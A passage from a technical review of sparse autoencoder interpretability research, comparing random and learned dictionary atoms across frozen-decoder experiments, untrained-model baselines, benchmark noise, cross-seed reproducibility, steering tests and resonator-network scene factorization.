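d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

where u is any direction at right angles to r, and training is free to choose it. Almost every feature is nearly perpendicular to r, so training can turn the atom until its cosine with the feature is about 0.6. A random atom's cosine with the same feature is typically around 0.02, and the best of all 73,728 reaches only 0.09. In terms of angles, the atom may rotate by 37°, which brings it from 90° away to 53° away. That is a long way from perfect alignment, but also a long way from chance.

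Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits, again with BatchTopK at layer 12. In this table, the lengths of the learned component follow from the cosines, and the last row repeats the Frozen Decoder with uniform atoms for comparison.

| Minimum cosine with starting direction | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
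| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (Frozen Decoder) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasize how little probing and editing change as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95, but the step from there to complete freezing is more informative. Compared with freezing, allowing a learned component of just 0.31 raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and causal editing from 0.56 to 0.68, which is well over half of the total gain from training on each score. They are right that small movements are enough for good scores. This doesn't show that the directions stay random in any sense that matters, because the small movements seem to produce most of the gain.

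This could happen, for example, if many atoms share a learned direction. Suppose ten active atoms each have a component of 0.31 along the same feature and otherwise point in unrelated random directions. With equal weights, the shared components add up to 3.1. The random parts, each 0.95 long, partly cancel, so their sum is only about 0.95 × √10 = 3.0 long. With 160 such atoms, the totals are about 50 and 12. A group of atoms can therefore represent a feature quite accurately even though each atom alone looks almost random.

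Korznikov and colleagues consider a similar objection, that SAEs might learn features collectively. They reply that the fully trained SAEs beat the best baseline by only 3% to 8% on probing with five latents. But five latents are few when 160 are active, and the probes use only the latents, not the atoms. It would be more direct to remove the random starting direction from each soft-frozen atom and compare what remains with the atoms of a fully trained SAE.

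If features are spread over groups in this way, part of the criticism still applies. Researchers label and steer single latents, as OpenAI did with its toxic persona latent, and a good score for the whole dictionary wouldn't justify that. The probing results are weak evidence for this, since the Soft-Frozen Decoder scores below both Frozen Decoders at layer 12 even though it reconstructs much better.

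The survey by Shi and colleagues comes closest to a published reply. They accept that the experiments limit what high scores establish about learned directions. They add that the biases, thresholds and whichever matrix isn't frozen are still trained, and that the results concern particular metrics and sites. Korznikov and colleagues now describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs, and do not claim to have confirmed a mechanism.

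### Editing only a few latents

An earlier experiment shows that a different kind of test can distinguish random atoms from trained ones. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". They removed and added a few latents in one sentence's activation to try to turn it into the activation for another sentence, such as one with a different name. They then counted how often the model's prediction after this edit matched its prediction when they substituted the other sentence's activation outright.

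This test is demanding because it limits how many latents can be changed. If activations are sums of many random atoms, changing enough of them can produce any edit, so success without a limit shows very little. The test also doesn't rely on descriptions of the latents, since a simple search chooses them separately for each sentence, whatever they might mean.

In tests by Makelov and colleagues, SAEs with atoms frozen at random values did much worse than ordinary SAEs when both had trained on sentences of the same type. Shi and colleagues correctly cite this as evidence that learned directions matter. But the frozen SAEs did about as well as ordinary SAEs trained on general web text. Those web-text SAEs often needed changes to 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect. For this task, training on the right data helped roughly as much as learning the atoms.

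The general SAEs were trained on different data and their atoms were learned, so the comparison with them changes two things at once. Makelov and colleagues also did not tune their SAEs extensively. Still, most published SAEs for language models are trained on general text, and this evidence does not support extending the specialised SAEs' good result to them.

### SAEs trained on untrained transformers

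Korznikov and colleagues kept a trained language model and made parts of the SAE random. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead trained ordinary SAEs on language models with random weights, so the models could not have learned any of the features the SAEs found.

The experiments used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and TopK SAEs with 32 active latents trained on 100 million tokens of text. The models were randomised in three ways. The first replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The second did the same but kept the trained token embeddings, and the third used Pythia's weights from before training. A control also gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, which removed even the identity of the words.

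For each SAE, Llama 3.1-70B described 100 latents. It then read passages with some tokens marked and judged from the description whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent. In the larger models, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The randomised models' explained variance and similar reconstruction measures were also closer to the trained model's than to the control's. The difference in interpretability between trained and randomised models was clearer in the smallest models, which fits an earlier Anthropic result in which such scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

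Heap and colleagues explain how a random network could produce interpretable latents. Suppose the input to a layer is already a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of the features and most of them are zero. A random weight matrix W turns this into Wx = (WD)z, so the same few features are active along new directions. An SAE trained on the output can therefore find properties of the text that the network has preserved. In their toy experiments, random networks with a nonlinear step even made some inputs look sparser. They leave open whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more in transformers.

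The identity of the current token is the information that randomised models preserve best. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers hold more abstract features. In the randomised models it stayed low, so their latents mostly fired on one or a few tokens.

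Such latents are very easy to describe. A reply in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* argues that this probably explains the similar scores, since a language model can easily predict where a latent fires if the description is a single word. The same discussion quotes Anthropic's 2023 account of its own random one-layer model, in which many latents fired on single tokens and nobody could make much sense of the others. People who look at the latents can therefore see a difference that is not visible in the average score.

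Chess allows a cleaner comparison because the board position is known exactly. Shi and colleagues review an experiment in which Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a transformer that had learned to predict chess moves, and on an untrained copy. Selected latents from the trained model reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for those from the untrained copy. So SAE latents do depend on what the network has learned when the test requires something that isn't visible in the input.

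That requirement is easy to violate by accident. SAEs scored 0.52 at the first layer of the trained chess model, which has little information about the board. When Karvonen and colleagues stopped counting pieces on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01. Heap and colleagues also doubt that chess is a good guide to language. Words name concepts and any given word is rare, so a random network that only preserves word identity contains many sparse, meaningful features. Chess transcripts provide far fewer such features.

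### What each score can certify

Comparing the two kinds of baseline lets us judge fairly precisely how informative a good result on each test is.

| Score | What a high value establishes | How it can arise without learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | The weighted atoms add up to something close to the activation | Many random atoms overlap with the activation by chance, which gives about 0.4 to 0.6 at layer 12 |
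| Automated interpretability | A language model can describe when the latents fire | Latents fire on single tokens, even in an untrained model |
| Sparse probing | At least one latent, or a few together, correlate with a known concept | A large dictionary contains some correlated latents by chance |
| Causal editing with a learned mask | Some set of latents changes one attribute and spares others | Completely random atoms gain little, but atoms that keep a cosine of 0.95 with a random start do nearly as well as trained ones |
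| Editing a few latents | A few latents control the behavior | Random atoms trained on the task equal learned atoms trained on general text |

None of the first three involves changing the language model's behavior, so none can show that the model uses a direction. A component that accounts for little of the variance can still have a large effect on the model's output. In an experiment described by Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues split each vector representing a concept in a language model into a part built from 16 directions, chosen for their influence on the model's output, and a remainder. The first part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept brought the new concept into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. An SAE that explains 85% of the variance could, in principle,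 miss nearly all of a component like that. Likewise, the difference between an explained variance of 0.79 and 0.85 could be trivial or could include most of what affects the model's output.

The benchmarks are also noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the standard tests five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed of the test. From the spread, he calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable:

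| Test | Smallest reliable difference | Fully trained minus best baseline at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent | 0.035 | 0.029 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.012 | 0.052 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.016 | about 0.02 |
| Causal editing | 0.004 | −0.008 |

The right-hand column is for BatchTopK and comes from Korznikov and colleagues. Their probing and editing figures are averages over three seeds, so Chanin's thresholds are only a guide. One-latent probing is too coarse to distinguish the trained SAE from the best frozen one in a single run, but with five latents the trained SAE scores clearly higher.

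The causal editing row is misleading by itself, because Chanin's threshold accounts only for the noise from rerunning the test. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, the trained SAE's editing score had a standard deviation of 0.049 across seeds. That is about six times the Soft-Frozen Decoder's slight lead (the difference between 0.720 and 0.728), so the result is a tie.

Because a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, Chanin tested whether probing accuracy reflects the quality of an SAE's atoms. He used 35 SAEs trained on artificial activations, for which the true feature directions are known. Accuracy with one latent correlated moderately with how well the atoms matched the true directions, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.70 on concepts that the SAEs could have learned. Probing therefore provides some information about the atoms, at least in artificial data.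 But with 16 latents and single features as targets, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, even though the average cosine between matched atoms and true directions varied from 0.56 to 0.79. He could not test automated interpretability or RAVEL this way because they need real text and a real language model.

Two other common tests did badly. One, spurious correlation removal, adapts the method that Marks and colleagues used to make a profession classifier ignore gender. At its usual setting, it ranked an SAE with perfectly correct atoms and latents below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The other, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether switching off latents harms detection of one concept more than detection of neighbouring concepts. Scores from its usual version did not correlate with atom quality, and in some settings the test's score fell as training went on. Shi and colleagues report that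 it had also given higher scores to SAEs on an untrained transformer than to SAEs on a trained one.

The most reliable test in Chanin's audit was a larger version of sparse probing, with 113 datasets instead of five. With a single latent, it can detect differences of 0.004, about a ninth of the smallest difference the five-dataset version can detect. Korznikov and colleagues used the five-dataset version. Running their baselines on the larger one would show whether the 0.03 gap between random and learned atoms is real. Even a clear gap would only measure correlation with named concepts, not the model's own use of those concepts.

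## Which approach finds the features the model uses

Suppose a language model represents "this text is in French" along a direction w at some layer, and a researcher proposes a vector d for that feature. The researcher could be claiming any of three things:

- d points along w, at least approximately.
- The activation contains information about whether the text is in French, and someone can decode it with d.
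- The model's output depends on how far the activation extends along d.

Evidence for one of these claims can easily be mistaken for evidence for another. Suppose d has a cosine of 0.6 with w. If French text adds 10w to the activation, the activation's dot product with d rises by 6, which is enough for reliable decoding if other features add little noise. Adding d to the residual stream moves the activation 60% as far along w as adding w itself, so steering works too. Successful decoding and steering therefore don't show that d points along the feature. Even a perfectly aligned d could have no effect on the output, for instance if no later layer uses that information.

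Better statistics can strengthen the evidence that a model's activations carry some information, but not that the model uses it. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) looks for SAE latents in Pythia-70M that carry information about the sentiment of film reviews. To rule out chance correlations, it gives each latent a synthetic copy, called a knockoff, with the same correlations to the other latents but no link to the sentiment labels. A latent counts only if it predicts sentiment clearly better than its knockoff. Of the 512 most active latents, 129 passed, at a threshold meant to keep false discoveries to 10%. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but a latent for legal citations would fail this test even if it were real. The test also involves no intervention on Pythia, so it can't show that the model uses the 129 latents that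 passed. Retrieval by the Hyperdimensional Probe has the same limitation.

### Random vectors and the direction of a feature

The case against random atoms is strongest on direction. Draw a vector of length 1 at random in n dimensions. All the vectors whose cosine with w is at least t form a cap on the unit sphere. Joining every point of the cap to the centre gives a cone, and for t up to about 0.7 this cone fits inside a ball of radius √(1 − t²). A ball's volume shrinks with the nth power of its radius, so the chance of landing in the cap is at most

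(1 − t²)^(n/2) ≤ exp(−n t² / 2)

The bound on the right also holds for larger t. Korznikov and colleagues' argument about soft-frozen atoms relies on it. The table applies it to Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions.

| Cosine with the feature | Chance for one random atom, at most | Chance for any of 73,728 atoms, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.5 | 10⁻¹²⁵ | 10⁻¹²⁰ |
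| 0.8 | 10⁻³²⁰ | 10⁻³¹⁵ |

The bound is loose for small cosines (the actual chance that any atom in the dictionary reaches 0.1 is about 6%), but the looseness hardly matters by 0.2. A larger dictionary doesn't help, because it would need at least 10²⁰ atoms for a decent chance of reaching even 0.2. Matching the atoms to the covariance of the activations helps somewhat, since it reduces the effective number of dimensions. But even if activations varied in only 300 dimensions, the chance that any atom reached 0.5 would be below one in a hundred billion.

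None of this counts against a codebook in a separate space, because its vectors aren't meant to be directions in the model's activation space. The Hyperdimensional Probe's codebook and Llama 3.1-8B's residual stream both happen to have 4,096 dimensions, so anyone could compute the cosine between **peso** and an activation, but it would be meaningless. If Bronzini and colleagues redrew the codebook and retrained the encoder, the probe should work as well as before, even though every vector would be different. The encoder does define a kind of direction for **peso**, which is the change in the activation that most increases the match with its codebook vector. That direction comes from labelled examples, as an ordinary probe's does, and it can vary between activations because the encoder is nonlinear.

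### Recovering features that are known in advance

An SAE's atoms can in principle point along the features a model uses. Nobody knows the true feature directions in a language model, so researchers test SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions.

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 feature directions at random in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They gave each SAE 3,200 atoms and a target of 20 active latents to match how the data was generated. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had an atom with a cosine above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK allows fewer alternative solutions because it strictly limits the number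 of active latents for each activation.

In a more realistic version, the rarest feature appeared in about 3 in a million activations and the most common in 6 in 100. All four types now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

These percentages count every feature equally, whether rare or common. If the recovered features were the most common ones, then given the frequency distribution, TopK's 43% would account for about 99% of all feature occurrences, and the other types' 7% to 9% would account for between 50% and 60%. TopK would then describe typical activations better than the 43% suggests, though a safety audit may need to find a rare feature.

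The test is also unusually crowded. The interference on a dot product has a standard deviation of √(20/100), or 0.45, compared with 0.26 for 160 vectors in Gemma-2-2B. But TopK succeeded in the same space when frequencies were equal, so crowding alone doesn't explain why the other three failed.

On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, partly frozen TopK SAEs performed nearly as well as fully trained ones, as was the case for the other SAE types. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK's advantage is an artifact of the artificial data. I don't think this follows, because if benchmark scores can't show that an SAE has found the features, as they argue, the scores also can't show that TopK has failed to find them.

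*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, about 34 of them active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and about two thirds belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", occurs only alongside a general one, such as "dog". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models presumably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

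No SAE type recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAE latents were the best detectors, with an F1 score of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels on the same activations averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. The information was therefore almost fully decodable, but the SAEs did not isolate it completely.

Matching pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that features overlapped more, these SAEs' reconstruction improved further while their feature recovery got worse. Matching pursuit works well when the right vectors are known, as with a random codebook, but during training its flexibility seems to let it build good reconstructions from the wrong vectors.

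Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAE types on this benchmark, with 20 and with 100 active latents. TopK again came first, with an average cosine between true features and learned atoms of 0.64 and 0.83, respectively. Matryoshka came last, with 0.31 and 0.38, though random atoms would score only about 0.13. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked Matryoshka first, but they didn't test plain TopK and measured recovery differently, so it remains unclear which type to prefer. Both groups agree that good reconstruction doesn't imply recovery of the true features.

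Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider their benchmark a best case, because every feature in it is a direction. A trained network may be easier in one respect, since training can reduce interference on typical inputs.

In both tests, the true features are essentially random directions, so each activation is a weighted bundle of vectors from a hidden random codebook. The bound above implies that a second random codebook would not help read it. Even if language models stored their features exactly as a VSA does, researchers would have to find the model's own vectors.

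### GPT-2's own vectors

Knittel and colleagues looked for those vectors in GPT-2's weights. They compared the token embeddings with one another, and did the same for the attention matrices and the output vectors of the feedforward layers. In each case the vectors were nearly orthogonal, except for those of related tokens, such as the variants of "the", which a random codebook would also have made nearly orthogonal.

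They then tried to describe the input weights of each first-layer neuron as an unweighted sum of embeddings, because a weighted sum of enough nearly orthogonal vectors can match anything. For every token, they listed the neurons with the most similar weights. This gave each neuron a set of candidate tokens, which they went through in order of similarity, keeping those that raised the cosine between the sum and the neuron's weights. They excluded tokens with a cosine below 0.05, and those with a cosine below 0.1 unless adding the token raised the sum's cosine by more than 0.04. The sums reached a cosine of at least 0.5 for more than 80% of first-layer neurons, and at least 0.3 for more than 95%. These counts include some contributions from attention heads.

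That sounds decisive, but unweighted sums can match a lot by chance too. The geometry is the same that lets random atoms rebuild an activation. Take an arbitrary direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions and 50,000 random vectors, about as many as GPT-2 has tokens. The 20 best-matching vectors have an average cosine of about 0.13 with that direction, and the cosine of their sum is about

(√20 × 0.13) / √(1 + 20 × 0.13²) ≈ 0.5

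The best 40 would reach about 0.6, and all of them would pass the limits of 0.05 and 0.1. This calculation assumes the search considers every token for every neuron, but Knittel and colleagues used shorter candidate lists, so chance would probably give them lower values. Running their procedure on randomised weights would show how much lower.

The words in the sums are better evidence than the cosines. One neuron's sum, which has a cosine of 0.69 with its weights, consists mostly of first names such as "Chris", "Kevin" and "Jeff", whereas random matches would be unrelated words. Some other sums are less coherent, such as one with "CNN", "Cold", "NBC" and "lying".

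In the middle layers, Knittel and colleagues added the output vectors of attention and feedforward layers to the pool. Even then, only 30% to 50% of neurons reached a cosine of 0.3. They also report one intervention, in which setting a neuron in the middle of the network to zero lowered the score of "to" as the next word after "In relation" but not after "I was listening", as the neuron's weights had suggested. This is evidence of use, but it covers only one neuron and two prompts.

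All this supports a codebook made of the model's own vectors far more than a random one. A neuron whose weights add up the embeddings of first names responds to those embeddings, but wouldn't respond to random vectors drawn for the same names. GPT-2 is also designed to reuse its token embeddings at the last layer to score next tokens, so moving the final activation along the embedding of "Paris" raises that token's score, apart from the effects of normalization. GPT-2's embeddings share only their near-orthogonality with a random codebook. However, a codebook of the model's own vectors misses many features, such as deliberately bad advice, because they have no token of their own.

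### Do different training runs find the same atoms?

If two SAEs start from different random values and learn the same atom, the match is probably not due to chance. But random dictionaries also score above zero on such a comparison, so two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning measure agreement relative to the random dictionaries' score.

Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* measures agreement between runs by taking each atom's highest cosine with any atom from another run and averaging over atoms. For a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, when agreement was still no higher than between random dictionaries. Agreement then rose for more than 1,000 epochs, to 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level. On Pythia-410M, it reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level.

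The ratio depends on the random baseline, which is lower for Pythia, so Pythia's higher ratio doesn't mean that its dictionaries agree better. In the small transformer's 128 dimensions, random atoms score about 0.3, so even identical dictionaries would reach a ratio of only 3.3. In Pythia-410M's 1,024 dimensions, random atoms score around 0.11, so the measured agreement is a cosine of roughly 0.5.

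*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports the same delay. With limited compute, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the agreement between atoms is still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training raises this agreement, but agreement on when latents fire improves more slowly.

Both results fit Korznikov and colleagues' finding that most atoms are still close to their random starting directions early in training. Other evidence indicates that atoms needn't stay there. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 atoms, on the same GPT-2 layer. They counted an atom as reappearing if another run had an atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, an atom reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most atoms reappeared in nearly every run,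 while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

Atoms that kept a cosine of 0.8 with unrelated random starting directions could hardly produce this result. Even if two of them moved as far as possible toward the same feature, each would have a component of only 0.6 along it, and the cosine between them would be about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. For that cosine to reach 0.7, each atom would need a component of about 0.84 along the feature, which leaves a cosine of at most 0.55 with its starting direction. The lazy-training account therefore looks wrong for most atoms in these SAEs, though the SAEs were trained on a smaller model than the ones Korznikov and colleagues used.

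Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found similar agreement on Pythia-70M. With 64 active latents, 64% of atoms had a match in each of two other runs after a billion training tokens. When they randomly rotated one of the dictionaries to check for chance matches, no pair passed the 0.7 threshold. Matched latents also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

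But agreement depends heavily on the settings. It was 56% with 128 active latents and only 3% with 256, where most latents were dead. Lim and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Paulo and Belrose in which two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared about 30% of their features. In *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, matched atoms from different runs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35.

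An atom with no match in another run isn't necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable atoms from one run together span much the same subspace as those from another. One would expect this if the model represents something in several dimensions without preferred axes. For example, two runs could describe the circle of weekdays equally well with different pairs of directions.

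A match across runs doesn't prove that an atom is correct, either. Absorption lowers the training loss, so it can produce the same misleading latent in every run. Lim and colleagues also used the same data in the same order for each run, which probably makes matches more likely.

### Does the output depend on the directions?

Gerasimov and colleagues then tested whether GPT-2's predictions depend on the stable latents, the ones that recur. They replaced the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction, left out some of the latents and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. In one condition they removed stable latents, and in the other they removed four times as many unstable ones, because stable latents fire more than twice as often. Removing the stable latents still worsened the predictions much more.

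This is good evidence that the stable part of a dictionary contains most of what GPT-2 needs for prediction. It is weaker evidence about individual directions, because stable latents also account for more of the activation's variance, and removing a larger piece of an activation tends to do more harm whatever its direction. A fairer test of direction would change the activation by the same amount each time and include random vectors.

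Kendiukhov (2026) ran such a test in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, though not on a language model. The model, AION-1, receives telescope images along with catalogue data, including a map of where the survey's software detected an object. When Kendiukhov shifted this map by 25 pixels and left the image unchanged, AION-1's estimate of a galaxy's brightness typically fell by 79%. Kendiukhov then tested which direction, added to the model's internal state, would best undo this drop.

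The simplest candidate is the difference of means, which is the average internal state with the correct map minus the average with a shifted one. Kendiukhov compared it with directions from 15 sparse dictionaries, which had between 2,048 and 32,768 atoms and 16 to 64 active latents. For each dictionary, the steering vector combined the atoms whose latents fired much more with the correct map than with a shifted one. Another baseline came from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most. All the vectors had the same length.

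| Vector added | Share of the lost estimate restored |
|---|---|
| Random vector | 13% |
| Sparse dictionaries | 26% to 75%, median 52% |
| Difference of means | 64% |
| PCA | 68% to 73% |

Every dictionary beat the random vector, but 13 of the 15 did worse than the difference of means, which takes one subtraction to compute. Only one dictionary beat PCA. The random control was necessary because longer random vectors restored up to 48% of the estimate.

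Three dictionaries that differed only in their random seed restored 63%, 64% and 46%. Reconstruction error did not predict how much a dictionary restored. The dictionary with the lowest error restored 54%, while the best one for steering reconstructed worse than average and had only about a tenth of its latents alive. A study that reports one dictionary from one seed could therefore support either conclusion about SAEs.

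The result favours learned directions over random ones, since PCA also learns its directions from activations without labels. But it counts against sparse dictionaries in particular, at least for a property that someone can already switch on and off. Computing the difference of means and selecting atoms sensibly are both possible only for such a property.

However, a single random vector is a weak baseline. The dictionaries benefited from a selection step that could also have been applied to a random dictionary. AION-1's internal state has 768 dimensions. By the same calculation as for GPT-2's neurons, the sum of the 32 vectors that best match the difference of means, out of 8,192 random ones, would have a cosine of about 0.5 with that difference. Such a sum might restore far more than 13%. Without that comparison, the experiment can't separate the benefit of learning the atoms from the benefit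 of choosing among many.

Evidence on language models is more scattered. In the causal editing test, a learned mask chooses among the random atoms of frozen decoders, and the resulting edits are barely better than an edit that changes nothing. In Makelov and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 Small, the advantage of learned atoms depended on the SAE's training data. On the steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues, which Chanin cites, SAE latents did worse than a difference of means, as they did in the astronomy model.

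Nobody seems to have combined these controls on a language model: vectors of equal length, the same selection step for learned and random atoms, and several SAE seeds. Using several seeds may matter most for findings that depend on one latent. OpenAI's toxic persona latent changed GPT-4o's behavior, which is direct evidence of an effect, but it is not known whether an SAE trained from another seed would contain a latent that works as well. This is important for an auditor who can train only one SAE.

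## Random codebooks built on learned features

Random vectors almost never point along a model's features, but they can still label learned features. A hybrid system learns its features and takes the symbols and the rules for combining them from a random codebook. The Hyperdimensional Probe and the soft-frozen SAEs also mix random and learned parts, but the clearest demonstration comes from computer vision, where the inputs are images rather than network activations.

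### Finding objects in an image

In *Compositional Factorization of Visual Scenes with Convolutional Sparse Coding and Resonator Networks*, Kymn, Mazelet and colleagues (2024) built a system that identifies and locates the known objects in an image.

The first step, convolutional sparse coding, learns a small set of image parts, such as the strokes that make up handwritten digits. It describes an image I as

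I ≈ Σ_j φ_j * A_j

Here φ_j is a part, and A_j is a map that gives the strength of that part at every position. The asterisk means placing a copy of the part at each position, scaled by its strength there, and adding up the copies. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the strengths, much as it does for a standard SAE. But each part can appear anywhere in the image, and an optimiser finds the maps for each image, whereas an SAE's encoder estimates its latents in one pass.

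The second step turns the maps into one long vector. Each part j gets a random vector **b**(j), each horizontal position x a vector **h**(x), and each vertical position y a vector **v**(y). The entries are complex numbers of length 1, so each is in effect an angle, and multiplying two entries adds their angles. Kymn and colleagues draw one random vector **h** and use its powers as the positions, which makes **h**(3) ⊙ **h**(5) equal to **h**(8). The image becomes

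z = Σ A_j(x, y) · **h**(x) ⊙ **v**(y) ⊙ **b**(j)

with the sum running over all parts and positions. Binding z with **h**(5) adds 5 to every x, which moves the whole image five pixels sideways. The codebook therefore needs only one vector **o** for each object, in a standard position. A scene with a single object is then

s = **h**(x′) ⊙ **v**(y′) ⊙ **o**

and the third step is to recover these three factors from s.

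### The resonator network

Anyone who knew two of the factors could unbind them and read off the third. Without that knowledge, the obvious method is to try every combination, which for 50 objects in a scene of 100 × 100 pixels means 500,000 comparisons. Frady, Kent and colleagues (2020), in *Resonator networks for factoring distributed representations of data structures*, proposed a faster search that keeps a running estimate of each factor. For bipolar vectors and a product s = **x** ⊙ **y** ⊙ **z**, the update for the first factor is

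x̂ ← sign( X Xᵀ (s ⊙ ŷ ⊙ ẑ) )

where the columns of X are the codebook entries that **x** could be. In words:

1. Multiply s by the current estimates of the other two factors. If both are right, this leaves exactly **x**.
2. Score every codebook entry by its dot product with the result.
3. Add up all the entries, each weighted by its score.
4. Keep only the sign of each number in the sum.

The same update then runs for the other factors, each with its own codebook, and the cycle repeats until the estimates stop changing. Each estimate can start as the sum of its whole codebook. Multiplying two such sums gives the sum of all their pairwise products, so with 100 entries per codebook, a single update tests 10,000 pairs at once, though with a great deal of interference.

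A rough calculation shows how the network gets from a noisy guess to the answer. Suppose there are three codebooks, each with 50 vectors of 2,500 entries, that errors are independent, and that ŷ and ẑ each have a cosine of 0.3 with the true factors. Their product with s then has a cosine of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 with **x**, while its cosines with the wrong vectors in the codebook are about 0, give or take 0.02. After the network takes the weighted sum and then the signs, x̂ has a cosine of about 0.48 with **x**. Updating ŷ then gives 0.70, and updating ẑ gives 0.98, after which the errors vanish. If both estimates start at 0.1, x̂ reaches only 0.06, the next update gives 0.03, and the cosines keep shrinking until a chance fluctuation raises them.

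This fits the behavior Frady and colleagues describe, in which the estimates wander for a while and then suddenly settle on the answer. They have no proof that the network converges, but in practice it very probably does as long as the number of combinations stays below a limit that grows with the square of the number of dimensions. That limit was almost a hundred times higher than for the other methods they tried.

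### Why learned parts work better than pixels

Kymn and colleagues compared their system with one that skips the sparse coding and encodes pixel brightness directly, as Σ I(x, y) · **h**(x) ⊙ **v**(y). They used three sets of images:

| Images | Parts | Objects in codebook | Vector dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes made of bars | 2, supplied by hand | 5 to 50 | 2,500 |
| Handwritten digits | 16, learned from 1,000 images | 10 | 10,000 |
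| Printed letters | Learned | 26 | 5,000 |

The test with bars ran 1,000 trials per codebook size. Each trial placed one shape at a random position in a 100 × 100 scene and ran the resonator for up to 100 iterations. The version with parts found the right shape and position more often than the pixel version, and in fewer iterations. With digits and a limit of 20 iterations, its accuracy stayed nearly perfect even for hundreds of possible positions. It also outperformed the pixel version on letters.

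For scenes with up to five shapes, the system found one object at a time and subtracted it. It scaled each subtraction by how well the proposed object matched the scene, so a wrong guess, which usually matches poorly, removed little from the scene. The version with parts was again more accurate, and its accuracy fell more slowly as shapes were added. The version with pixels failed most often when shapes overlapped.

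The formula for z explains the difference. When the symbols are nearly orthogonal, the dot product of two encoded images, divided by the number of dimensions, is approximately

Σ A_j(x, y) · B_j(x, y)

where A and B are the two images' maps. For the pixel version, it is the overlap of the pixels themselves. Random vectors thus preserve whatever similarity the inputs already had, and adding dimensions only makes the copy more exact.

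A horizontal bar six pixels long shares five pixels with the same bar moved one pixel to the right, so their pixel vectors have a cosine of 0.83, and a resonator can easily settle on the wrong position. If the bar is one of the parts, each image has a single active entry in that part's map, at a different position, so the cosine is close to 0. Similarly, a horizontal and a vertical bar that cross share a pixel but belong to different maps.

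Kymn and colleagues have further evidence that correlation is the problem. When they applied whitening, a linear transformation that removes correlations between inputs, to the digits, accuracy improved for both encodings. Sparse parts still needed fewer iterations.

The codebook also offers a way to detect when the search fails. Kymn and colleagues measure confidence as the gap between the best and second-best match scores, divided by the best score. In one test with digits, this measure separated correct answers from wrong ones well and let them stop the search early without losing accuracy.

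These results show that learned sparse parts and random symbols can complement each other, but the task suited the method. The ten digits in the scenes were the same ten images stored in the codebook, so the system never had to recognise new handwriting. It also relied on the rule that moving an object in the image moves its parts in the maps by the same amount. Nobody knows of such a rule for the features in a language model's activations.

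### Returning a result to a language model

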